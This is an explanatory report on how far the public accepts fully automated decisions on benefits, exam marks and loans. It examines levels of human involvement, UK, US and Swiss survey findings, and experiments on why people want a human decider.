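# Public acceptance of automated decisions on benefits, exam marks and loans made without human oversight

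## What an automated decision is and where people still take part

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which software produces the result. Benefit agencies, exam boards and lenders use software to work out what a claimant should receive, what mark an answer earns or whether an applicant may borrow. Sometimes an official, an examiner or a loan officer considers the case before the result takes effect. When nobody does, the decision is fully automated. Much of the research on public acceptance concerns how willing people are to go without this human review.

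UK government guidance uses "automated decision-making" more loosely, to also cover software that only assists a human judgement, as Williamson (2026) notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, uses the term just as broadly. A figure for "automated decisions" can therefore include many that a person made.

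### How software reaches a result

Entitlement to a benefit starts from conditions in law, which programmers can write out one by one. An invented scheme, for example, pays £400 a month, takes away 50p for each pound of earnings above £200, and pays nothing to anyone with more than £10,000 in savings. A claimant who earns £500 and has no savings is £300 over the earnings threshold, so they lose £150 and receive £250. The software gives that answer every time, and the claimant can check it by hand.

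Agencies also use software to estimate which claims deserve a closer look. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this with requests for advances, the early payments open to new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to Counsel, the department's model was trained on data about past fraudulent requests. It gives each new request a risk score, and requests above a threshold go to staff. No statute sets out the score, and claimants could not calculate it themselves.

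For exam answers, Williamson describes five ways to get from text to mark. The simplest is a scoring rule, such as one mark for writing "oxygen" and none otherwise, which includes the principal examiner's rulings on misspellings and on whether the chemical symbol is acceptable. A second kind of system measures features chosen by its designers, such as length or complexity of vocabulary, and combines them in whatever way best predicts human examiners' marks on a set of sample answers. A deep neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable numbers) also learns from marked answers, but works out its own features. Developers can also take a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and either train it further on marked answers or give it the mark scheme and ask for a mark. The last method needs few or no marked answers, which appeals to exam boards because they rarely reuse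 questions.

A credit score condenses an applicant's financial history into a number that a lender can use to estimate the chance of default. The lender then needs a cut-off for that chance. Suppose it earns *G* if the borrower repays the loan and loses *L* if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, that is, when *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* at £100 and *L* at £900, the cut-off is 10%. Real lenders also weigh other factors, such as funding costs, partial recovery and regulation, but the division of labour is similar. A model trained on past borrowers estimates *p*, and managers decide how much risk is too much. The system can then refuse an applicant with an 11% risk without anyone at the lender considering that applicant.

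People write a fixed rule, which states how the facts determine the result. For a learned model, people choose the examples and the type of model, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. A bad rule produces the same kind of error for everyone it covers, and a critic can point to the line responsible. A learned model can reproduce the biases of the examiners or officials whose past decisions it was trained on, and those biases may not be traceable to any particular line. An expert can still read exactly how some learned models work, such as a simple statistical model that weighs a handful of named features, but nobody can do this for a deep neural network. Williamson also warns that non-specialists may expect software to be consistent even when it is wrong, whereas a generative language model can give the same answer different marks on different occasions.

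People outside these organisations often call all of this "AI" or "the algorithm", understandably, since they see only a form go in and an answer come out. Many systems also combine methods, applying a fixed cut-off to a learned score. Professionals don't have a settled vocabulary either. According to Williamson, "AI marking" and "automated scoring" have no fixed technical meaning. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* does make a distinction, exempting quizzes that software marks using rubrics programmed by academic staff, though a student taking such a quiz would have little reason to notice the difference.

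### Four levels of human involvement

The kind of software is one question and the place of the person is another. For the second, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) provide a usable scale in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. Their questionnaire described seven decisions, one of them whether a person should get a loan given their credit history, and respondents picked the best way to make each:

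1. Only a human should decide, with no AI involved.
2. A human should decide, with advice from an AI system on what the best decision might be.
3. An AI system can decide, but "a human should always check the decision and intervene if necessary".
4. An AI system can decide "independently and automatically".

Most answers fell on the middle two levels. Engineers call the second level "human in the loop" and the third "human on the loop".

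All three kinds of decision can be made at any level. In the table, the advance request at DWP and the multiple-choice quiz at Birmingham are real arrangements, and the rest are possible ones.

| Level | Benefit | Exam | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | An officer reads a request for hardship money and decides it | An examiner marks an essay against the mark scheme | A loan officer reads bank statements and interviews the applicant |
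| Person with AI assistance | An employee approves or declines an advance request that a model flagged | An examiner marks, and a large gap from a parallel AI mark triggers a second look | An underwriter sees a score and a recommendation, then decides |
| AI with possible human intervention | Software sets an award, and an officer checks it and can stop it | Software marks each answer, and an examiner checks the mark and can change it | Software approves or refuses, and a credit officer checks the result and can reverse it |
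| AI alone | Software recalculates an award from reported earnings and pays it | Software marks a multiple-choice quiz | A website refuses an applicant who falls below the cut-off |

Two entries in the bottom row run on fixed rules, so "AI alone" is a slightly misleading name for them. Baumann and colleagues told respondents that AI meant software that learns from data, and their examples included Siri and self-driving cars. Under that definition, the Swiss answers don't cover a plain benefits calculator, though respondents may not have kept the definition in mind.

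The third level is also ambiguous, which matters if the survey is read as support for "human oversight". In the usual sense, a person on the loop monitors a system and can step in, but under the Swiss wording the person *always* checks. A manager who looks over weekly refusal rates meets the usual description but falls well short of the Swiss one. Williamson raises the same problem for exams and asks how far it counts as human review if experts watch the statistical behaviour of machine-marked questions without reading the answers.

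### Cases that strain the scale

Williamson, drawing on legal research by Tjong Tjin Tai, treats software as the decision-maker if its output takes effect automatically. On this view, a person who approves the output without challenge is merely the means by which it takes effect. A clerk who confirms every result unread appears on an organisation chart as a human in the loop, but by this test the clerk's cases belong on the fourth level. That seems right, because the claimant would have received the same result without the clerk.

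It is hard to tell this clerk from a genuine reviewer. A clerk who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may not be checking, or the software may be right 99 times in 100, and the agreement rate alone cannot show which is true. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. An employer could test for some of this by inserting a few deliberate errors. Williamson notes that even a willing reviewer may do worse at checking than at the original task, especially when most of the material is correct.

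A bought-in score causes a different difficulty. Suppose a credit reference agency computes a score and a lender refuses everyone below 600. The agency has refused nobody, and the lender may be unable to explain the number. Each could say that the other one decided. The scale still gives an answer if one ignores the boundary between the companies and looks for anyone, in either firm, who considered this applicant before the refusal. Here there is no such person, so the refusal is on the fourth level. Adding a lender's employee who must follow the number and cannot see behind it would not move it. (Data protection law has its own test, "solely automated", which need not give the same result.)

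Some systems can approve cases alone but must pass possible refusals to staff. Approvals are then on the fourth level and refusals on the second, so the level depends on the route a case takes. This can make headline percentages misleading. A lender could truthfully report that 90% of its decisions are fully automated even though a person considers every refusal. The 2024 survey of UK finance firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, had a similar category. It classed systems as "semi-autonomous" when people oversee critical or ambiguous decisions, according to JD Supra's *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey*.

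DWP's advances model is similar to this design in that the software flags requests and an employee approves or declines them. *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) reports a median extra delay of one day for flagged requests that staff then approved. A score put these claimants in the slower queue, though no official objected to anything they had done. DWP describes another model that scans the messages claimants send to their case managers and predicts from the words whether a message may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can deal with urgent ones sooner. That model does not decide entitlement and is not on the scale, though it can affect who hears back first.

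One way of marking exams is neither fully automated nor fully human, because neither the examiner nor the program alone decides the mark. Each marks the same answer, and the board averages the two marks. If the examiner gives 12 and the program gives 16, the candidate receives 14.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

How much it matters that no person is involved in a decision depends partly on the stakes. Whether the software is simple or sophisticated, a decision is high-stakes when it has a large effect on someone's life, a mistake is hard to undo, and the person affected has no alternative.

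According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. That is roughly £570 each, which is little to a bank but a lot to a household waiting for its first benefit payment. Exam marks matter because of what people can do with them. Williamson treats qualifications as a currency that people exchange for jobs and further study, and that holds its value only while the public trusts it.

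Decisions are often harder to reverse than the formal rules suggest. An agency can pay arrears, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. An exam board can correct an A-level grade, but by then the university may have given the place to someone else. By contrast, a teacher can re-mark a class quiz the next morning without any harm to the student.

Loans differ from benefits and exam marks because a refused borrower can try another lender, though this may not help if that lender relies on the same bought-in score. A benefits claimant has no other department to apply to, and an exam candidate cannot take a finished script to another board. Loans also vary more, since being refused a store card has little in common with being refused a mortgage. For exams, Williamson holds that a board should have more evidence as the stakes rise and as software has more influence on the final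 mark, with the most evidence needed where software marks alone.

### How far automation has gone

According to official descriptions of the model that screens requests for British benefit advances, staff decide whether to refuse a request. DWP reports that in 2024–25 the model was around three times better than random selection at finding risky requests. This comparison relies on staff decisions about both the flagged and the randomly selected requests, so it would overstate the model's performance if the flag itself made staff more suspicious. The number of refusals is small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's most senior official telling MPs that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, with a direct saving of under £5 million. If 2024–25 was a typical year, that is about one such refusal for every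 600 advances paid. These figures do not cover the software that calculates awards from fixed rules, which draws less attention and may determine far larger sums.

People still do most of the marking in England's public exams, and Ofqual's rules do not allow AI as the sole marker. AI is promising for checking the quality of marking and for training markers, but Ofqual (2026) considers it "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Most candidates also still write by hand, so software would have to read their handwriting before it could mark their answers. By contrast, Williamson calls automated essay scoring well established in the GRE, a test for entry to graduate study, and in TOEFL, a test of English for speakers of other languages.

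Of the three, lending is the hardest to describe precisely, because the best recent figures cover finance in general. The latest come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted jointly with the FCA. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. Among the 105 that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents (software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal), but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Most agents make recommendations for people to decide on. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take steps such as approving customer outcomes. These figures are of little use for judging ordinary credit scoring, where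 a score and a cut-off can refuse an applicant without an agent. The share of loan decisions that no person sees could therefore be far above 2%.

Banking leaders expect much more automation. In a survey of 300 of them in 31 countries, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). Two technology vendors, SAS and Microsoft, took part in the research and have an interest in the result, and the question covered a longer period than the British one about planned agents. The survey also found that 42% of the banks lacked a defined "kill switch" for turning off a model that crosses preset limits. This matters for the third level of the scale, because a supervisor at such a bank might see a model going wrong and have no agreed way to stop it.

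## What surveys say about accepting such decisions

In recent American and Swiss surveys, fewer than one person in ten would leave decisions such as loans to software alone. Many more would accept software that advises a person, or that a person checks. The percentages depend a good deal on the question asked, and some of the most quoted figures do not measure acceptance.

### What acceptance means

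Acceptance is a person's willingness to have a decision made in a given way. People can state it in a survey or show it through their choices, for example when a borrower picks a lender whose software answers at once over one whose loan officers take a week. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) review 251 studies of public attitudes in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and define acceptance similarly, as a behavioural willingness to use AI. They note that researchers often use the word interchangeably with "attitude", "opinion" and "trust".

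Trust is the expectation that a system, or the organisation running it, will get things right. Suppose a claimant's benefit follows a fixed rule, like the £400-a-month scheme above. She thinks the agency's software is unreliable because it once misread her payslip, but she still prefers it to an officer because it pays on the day she reports her earnings, while an officer takes three weeks. Each month she works out the award herself and complains if it is wrong. She can accept the process without trusting it because the rule is simple enough to check. If the agency used a learned risk score instead, she could not check the result this way and would have to trust the agency or give up the benefit.

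CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found that 2,500 US adults surveyed in March 2026 were less comfortable with AI handling their finances or making medical diagnoses than with AI proofreading. This finding is about comfort, and people often agree to things that make them uneasy, as nervous flyers do. Handling someone's finances is also a service to that person, whereas a lender's software decides on loan applications for the lender.

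Some people go along with a process only because they have no choice. If a benefits agency closes its counters and takes claims only through a website, every claimant will use the website, including those who hate it, so a usage figure of 100% wouldn't show how many were willing.

Legitimacy concerns whether an organisation has the right to make a decision the way it does. A borrower who is refused a loan may still think the lender was entitled to use a score, while a benefits claimant who was paid in full may object that the agency brought in the software without asking the public. The claimant's objection has some support. In a survey reported by TechRound, a technology news site, 52% wanted public involvement before AI is introduced into public services, and only 20% would leave the matter to technical specialists.

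Trust gets most of the attention in this literature. Biały and colleagues counted more than 100 uses of the word per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on it. A headline about "trust in AI" may therefore be based on a survey question about comfort, concern or willingness, so it is worth checking the question before relying on the number.

### Who should make the final call

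The most recent large survey comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University. They surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on these without human supervision. Between 45% and 54% would not use AI in them at all.

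Others would let AI assist but not make the final decision (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). For parole, the three answers add up to less than 90%, so if respondents could choose only one, more than one in ten were unsure or skipped the question. A fair number of people seem not to have a settled view.

The university's summary gives only a range for the five decisions, not separate figures for loans and college admission, but an earlier wave suggests that the differences are small. ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025) reports that 7% to 9% of New Jersey residents wanted AI to make the final decision in the same five areas, so the figures for loans and college admission were within about two points of each other. The researchers questioned 1,728 people in the state that summer, according to NJ ACTS, a New Jersey medical research alliance.

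A market research company recruited the 2026 respondents online, using quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region rather than random selection. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, for example, but not for every trait that leads someone to join an online panel. If panel members are more comfortable with technology than the general public, the survey will overstate acceptance. The researchers also weighted by internet use, which should reduce this problem. An error of a few points would not turn one in ten into a majority.

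The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, and 27% now use one every day. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, comments that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." The survey answers show little sign that people want to hand over more decisions as they get used to the technology, though perhaps they eventually will.

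Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor, gave a different explanation when commenting on an earlier American poll (Quinnipiac University, 2025). She said that the public objects to AI influencing jobs, loans and healthcare. She thought people were more open to its use in policing, possibly because they see that as protecting society. The Rutgers figures fit her point about loans, but they fit her point about policing less well, since parole also protects society and only 26% would let AI even assist with it.

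### Benefits and loans in the UK

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* is the best guide to British opinion on benefits and loans. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. They invited a random sample of people from a randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 UK residents took part, or 62% of those invited. Most answered online, but 222 answered by telephone, including some people who don't use the internet.

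Respondents rated eight uses of AI, including assessing people's eligibility for welfare benefits and their likelihood of repaying a loan. They said how beneficial each use seemed and, separately, how much it concerned them. For welfare, 47% considered the use beneficial and 59% were concerned about it. Those figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of respondents gave both answers.

The institute then subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating to get a "net benefit" score. The average was negative for welfare and positive for loans. An average near zero can conceal strong opinions, because someone with equally strong hopes and fears gets the same score as someone who doesn't care. Respondents also picked benefits and concerns from lists, and the table gives the three most common of each.

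| | Welfare eligibility | Loan repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of this use of AI | 18% | 24% |
| Average net benefit | Negative | Positive |
| Benefit: faster and easier | 52% | 58% |
| Benefit: less human error | 39% | 41% |
| Other leading benefit | Saves money, 43% | Less likely to discriminate, 44% |
| Concern: overreliance on technology | 60% | 57% |
| Concern: accounting for individual differences | 60% | 59% |
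| Concern: transparency | 54% | 54% |

The leading concerns are almost the same for loans and welfare, so they do little to explain why loans are rated more favourably. The perceived advantages differ more. For loans, 44% thought AI less likely to discriminate. That answer was not in the top three for welfare, so at most 39% chose it there, if it was offered at all. Saving money was in the top three instead. People whose claims are at stake may care little about saving the state money, but this is a guess about motives that the survey was not designed to test.

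Concern about AI in welfare rose from 44% in the previous survey, in 2022–23, to 59%. The institute advises caution in comparing the two, because they questioned different people, the first left out Northern Ireland, and the second deliberately included extra people from some groups. Weighting should correct for most of these differences. With a sample this size, chance would normally move a result by only about two points either way, so a 15-point rise probably reflects some real change. Concern also rose for every other use that appeared in both surveys, from cancer scans to driverless cars. A more negative view of AI in general would explain that better than anything specific to the benefits system, especially as most people had never heard of AI being used there.

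People on low incomes, whom the benefits system affects most, were less favourable than people on higher incomes. Their net benefit scores were lower even after the analysts allowed for age, gender, education, digital skills and awareness of each use. The institute defined low income as a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size, which covered 1,319 respondents. This group was less concerned than average about chatbots such as ChatGPT (42% against 47%), so it was not hostile to AI in general.

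Black respondents were more concerned about welfare than the public as a whole, at 71% against 59%. Only 198 took part, although the institute had approached every Black member of the panel. A group that size has a margin of error of at least six points either way, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. National averages can hide such differences. An agency that cites the 47% who see a benefit is relying mostly on the views of people who will never make a claim.

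In answer to a more general question in the survey, 63% said they were not comfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, and 65% said an option to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI. The researchers then told respondents that many AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than people but cannot always explain their decisions. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, while 62% wanted decisions always to come with an explanation. The 62% seems to include the 37% who thought humans should always decide.

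Taken at face value, the answers mean that people would accept more mistakes in return for explanations. Among those aged 55 and over, the most popular answer was that "humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them". This combines a human decision-maker with an explanation, so it is unclear which of the two people wanted. Those aged 18 to 34 favoured the milder "sometimes an explanation should be given even if it reduces accuracy". Neither answer specified how much accuracy would be lost, and someone willing to give up one correct decision in a thousand for an explanation might not give up one in ten.

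### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

As in Britain, opinion in Switzerland became less favourable between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. Besides asking about levels of human involvement, Baumann and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". Across the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. Average acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven (the paper gives both counts).

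On the four-level scale, the share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Much of that increase came from people who would previously have let AI decide with a human check, a group whose share fell from 30% to 26%. Support for AI alone fell from 8% to 7%, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

Views on loans shifted more than views on most of the other decisions. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone), the average answer for loans rose from 2.55 to 2.81, while the average for all seven decisions, calculated from the published shares, rose by only about 0.14. Men's acceptance fell significantly only for loans, whereas women's fell for five of the seven decisions. Across all seven, the views of people with university degrees hardly changed, while people with less education became more critical.

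Baumann and colleagues link the change to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. By the second, 96% of respondents had heard of it. The timing fits, but comparing two surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in those 17 months, including much heavier news coverage of AI. The second survey is also three years old. The British results suggest that concern was still high, and probably higher, at the end of 2024, but the two studies asked different questions, so their figures don't form a single trend.

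### A right to a human, and other recent polls

In a spring 2026 Johns Hopkins University poll, 70% of Americans said that help from a real human should be a legal right. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reports that about 73% wanted this legal right in government, 74% in education and essential services, and 79% when an AI "decides against you". Supporters included people from different political parties and daily users of AI.

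People can support this right and still accept automated decisions, since they may choose not to use it. A claimant might be happy for software to approve her claim in seconds and want a person only if it rejects the claim. She would answer yes to the Johns Hopkins question and still accept a system in which most cases never reached an official. The Rutgers question was stricter, since it asked who should make the final decision. Someone could consistently let software decide the easy cases and insist on a human for the rest. Neither poll measures how many people think that way.

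Most people also want to know when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about them. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77% said schools should disclose when AI evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either statement. None of the American, British and Swiss surveys described here covers exam marking directly, and the question about schools comes closest. Questions about college admission are a poor substitute, because admission involves judging a whole applicant rather than marking an answer.

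Other British polls cover public services in general. In an Ipsos survey for the consultancy Deloitte and the think tank Re:State, reported in Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*, 37% saw AI in public services as a risk and 23% as an opportunity. About half (51%) thought it could reduce human contact, and 47% worried that overreliance on technology would reduce human oversight. People aged 16 to 34 were almost evenly split, with 34% seeing a risk and 31% an opportunity.

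International findings are broadly similar. BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises governments on digital services, surveyed 48,500 people in 44 countries. It reported that nearly two-thirds wanted human oversight of AI-enabled services, particularly for complex or consequential decisions. BCG has a commercial interest in public demand for such services, so its finding on oversight is a little more persuasive than its more positive findings. However, the term "human oversight" is as ambiguous here as elsewhere.

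### What these figures cannot show

Few survey respondents know much about these systems. In the UK, 82% had not heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims, so most of them probably first learned of it from the questionnaire. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not ask about personal experience of such systems, because people would struggle to say whether they had any. Americans in the Rutgers survey judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing at random. Daily users, most of whom said they understood the basics, got 49%.

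Someone who knows little about how a machine works may still object on principle to it refusing people money, and learning more need not change their mind. Other objections are more likely to weaken as people learn more. Nesta, a British innovation charity, brings together groups of over 100 representative members of the public to assess particular AI tools, according to Peach, who directs the work. One group considered Magic Notes, which helps social workers take notes and write reports. TechRound reports that after the workshops 74% felt its benefits outweighed its risks, and that support rose as people came to understand how it worked and how staff reviewed its output. It also reports that only 13% had been satisfied with the existing social care process, but that was a different question, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how far opinion changed. A note-taking tool is also much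 easier to accept than software that refuses a claim.

The scenarios are also hypothetical, so respondents answer without having just been refused a loan or waiting for rent money. For benefits, people's behaviour tells us little more, because claimants cannot go to another provider. Lending would allow a better test, in which a lender let applicants choose between an instant automated decision and a loan officer's decision in three days, on the same terms, and counted how many chose each. If most chose the automated decision, surveys in which fewer than one in ten people would leave the final decision to AI would seem a poor guide to what borrowers do. Those surveys might still accurately reflect what rules borrowers want, since people can use a convenient service and still vote to restrict it.

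Question wording makes a large difference even within one survey. In the second Swiss wave, respondents rated a decision by an AI system as rather or definitely acceptable in 32% of answers, but only 7% chose AI alone as the best way to make the decision. People may accept arrangements they wouldn't choose, or many respondents may have pictured a human checking the AI's decision, even though the first question didn't mention one. The 7% who preferred AI alone and the 26% who preferred AI with a human check add up to 33%, close to the 32%, which fits the second explanation but could be a coincidence. A campaigner could accurately quote the 7% and a vendor the 32%.

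The definition of "AI" also varies between surveys. Unlike the Swiss definition, the British one covered computers performing complex tasks usually associated with human reasoning, which is broad enough to include a benefits calculator running on fixed rules. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that favours wider use of AI, notes from earlier British surveys that questions about AI in general tend to get more negative answers than questions about a specific use with a clear benefit.

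Answers to general questions about AI can also reflect politics. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats in the Rutgers surveys who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. The change of president in between seems a likelier cause than how AI performed. The parties were closer on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

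The most serious gap is that respondents rarely hear what the alternative would be. They take account of human decision-makers' backlogs and mistakes only if they think of these themselves. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 27,000 people in 27 of those countries, according to Thomas. Frey and Thomas report that fewer than one in three felt they could easily receive public benefits if they needed them. That figure reflects doubts about eligibility as well as paperwork and does not measure opinions of human officials, but it suggests that many people would compare software with a service they already find difficult.

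Two polls did include a drawback of relying on people. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports a survey of 2,000 UK residents in which 55% preferred human-led public services even if they were slower. That majority is far smaller than the polls on oversight might suggest. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. Doubts about accuracy therefore can't be the whole reason for wanting a person there, at least in medicine. But respondents who chose both did not have to accept waiting longer or paying more.

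A better question would tell people how long each kind of decision takes and how often it is wrong. It might offer a choice between an officer who decides in six weeks and gets 8 claims in 100 wrong, and software that decides in a day and gets 5 in 100 wrong (these figures are invented). Researchers could then vary the figures at random between groups to see at what point people's preferences change. Studies of this general type, known as survey experiments, made up only 12% of those that Biały and colleagues reviewed, while nearly 60% used ordinary surveys.

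## Why people want a person to decide

A claimant who wants an official to decide her case may expect a better result. She may also care how the agency treats her, whatever the result. More accurate software would ease worries about results but might not help someone who finds the process insulting. Researchers distinguish *procedural fairness*, which is how fairly a decision is made, from *outcome favourability*, which is whether it goes the applicant's way. For example, an applicant whose lender loses half the paperwork but still approves the loan gets a favourable outcome from a poor procedure.

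Polls mostly ask people what they want rather than why. Vignette experiments provide a little more evidence about their reasons. Researchers write several versions of a short scenario, changing a detail such as who decides, and give each version to a randomly chosen group. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail probably caused the difference.

### Comparing people with software

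Lee ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018. According to Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) in *Humans versus machines*, participants considered human decisions fairer than an algorithm's for hiring and evaluating workers, tasks that seem to need human skills. They saw no difference in fairness for assigning and scheduling work, which seem more mechanical. Their comments suggest that they expected managers to have relevant skills and worried that an algorithm would judge candidates in too standardised a way.

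In benefits work, calculating an award from reported earnings resembles scheduling, while deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment resembles hiring. People could therefore accept software for one part of a claim and reject it for another. Biały and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider literature, where people are more supportive of AI that adds to human abilities and more sceptical of AI that seems to replace judgement.

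Kern and colleagues tested more kinds of decision on a better sample. In July 2021, about 3,900 people from a randomly recruited German panel each read scenarios about a bank, an employer, a prison and an employment agency. In one version, a computer program decided alone. In another, the program made a recommendation to an employee, who then decided. In a third, an employee decided using information from the program.

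On average, respondents rated decisions made by the program alone as the least fair. They rated decisions made by an employee after a program's recommendation about as fair as those made mainly by an employee, and fairer in the case of the bank. They objected to full automation most in hiring and early release from prison. Kern and colleagues suggest that banking and unemployment decisions may seem easier to standardise, but they did not ask respondents about this. That explanation would fit Lee's results.

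Every version involved a computer, so the study can't show how people would rate a loan officer working without one. Respondents also gave almost the same answers about fairness as about acceptability (the rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means identical ordering). People may accept what they consider fair, or many may have answered both questions without much thought.

A more recent American experiment found a large gap between how acceptable people found human and AI assessment for mortgages. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) recruited 777 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each to one of four scenarios. Participants imagined being the applicant or prisoner and rated how acceptable it was for an employee to assess them, then how acceptable it was for an AI system to do so instead.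 The table shows the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

| Purpose of the assessment | Employee acceptable | AI acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Hiring a software engineer | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Setting a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Setting a health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The gap for insurance almost disappears because participants had a low opinion of the human alternative. This was an insurer's employee judging the risk of heart disease, while the AI came from a medical organisation. Across the four scenarios, the figures for employees varied by 30 points and those for AI by only 15, so the size of the gap depended more on how people saw the employee than on how they saw the AI.

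The 26-point gap for mortgages may overstate the effect of replacing a person with AI. In the scenario, an insurance company had built the AI from data about minority applicants, so some participants may have objected to the supplier or the data. Everyone also rated the employee first, which invited a comparison. The assessment affected only the interest rate, so the figures don't measure what people would think of software that refuses them a mortgage.

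### Unusual circumstances and harsh rules

One argument for having a person decide is that some applicants have relevant circumstances that the application form does not cover. Software works only with the data it receives, so it misses these circumstances, but a person can notice them and take them into account. If a fair decision takes account of every relevant fact, these applicants need a person to decide.

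One participant in Bosri and colleagues' study pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may not have a long credit history. Another said that someone whose past makes them look risky may now be in a better position. Lee's result for hiring also supports the argument, as do Nagtegaal's experiments. According to Kern and colleagues, Nagtegaal found that public employees considered decisions on complex tasks procedurally fairer when a person made them.

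An officer with 60 files to clear by Friday may miss a letter explaining a gap in earnings, which software built on a language model could read. The officer may also see something suspicious in an ordinary case. Suppose 10 applicants in 100 are unusual. The officer gets 2 of those 10 wrong and 9 of the 90 ordinary ones, while the software gets 6 and 3 wrong. The software makes fewer mistakes overall, 9 against 11, but it gets 60% of the unusual cases wrong and the officer only 20%. An applicant with an unusual case is therefore right to want the officer. An applicant with an ordinary case should want the software, but she may prefer the officer if she mistakenly thinks her case is special.

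A person may also be able to bend a rule. The invented benefit scheme described earlier pays nothing to anyone with more than £10,000 in savings. Software that refuses a claimant with £10,040 has every relevant fact and applies the rule correctly, but the result seems harsh. Any fixed rule will sometimes give a result that the people who wrote it would not have wanted. A person can recognise such a case and make an exception, and a decent system leaves room for that. Some participants in the mortgage scenario valued employees' compassion and their power to override a decision based strictly on data.

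However, an official who can bend the rule may do so for some claimants and not others. Participants worried that employees would favour people from similar backgrounds, discriminate by race or appearance, give in to pressure to meet quotas, or be in a bad mood. Leniency that depends on which official handles the case is hard to call fairer than a strict rule. An agency could instead soften the rule itself, for example by reducing payments gradually above £10,000, and the software would then treat everyone with £10,040 alike. This works only for hardships that the agency can foresee.

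People may want a person to decide mainly because a person can show mercy. If so, they should mind full automation more when an agency cuts payments than when it offers help. Kern and colleagues varied both the level of automation and the type of decision, and respondents considered cuts less fair than support. But the main analysis does not test whether having a human decider mattered more for cuts, so the idea is plausible but untested.

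### Being heard and being respected

A claimant may want to tell her story even when she expects to lose. The argument is that people who stand to lose money or a home should have a hearing, which requires a listener who understands, and software does not understand. None of these experiments gave one group a chance to speak and denied it to another, so they support this argument only indirectly. One of Bosri's participants wanted a say for a practical purpose, complaining that it is difficult to understand why an automated system gave a particular assessment, which makes it harder to appeal against an unfair decision.

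An official can listen kindly to a claimant and then apply a score that he cannot change. A chatbot can take down a long account, ask follow-up questions and pass every detail to whoever decides. The chatbot may do better than a hurried official if a hearing matters because it brings out facts, but no improvement to the chatbot will help if the hearing matters because another person has paid attention.

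A concern for respect also lies behind the complaint that gives Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues' *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) its title. They ran three experiments on whether people find algorithmic decisions just and whether different styles of explanation change their minds. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and a lack of dignity. On this view, respect means judging people as individuals. Because a score is based on the records of others who resemble them, refusing someone because of it fails to respect them.

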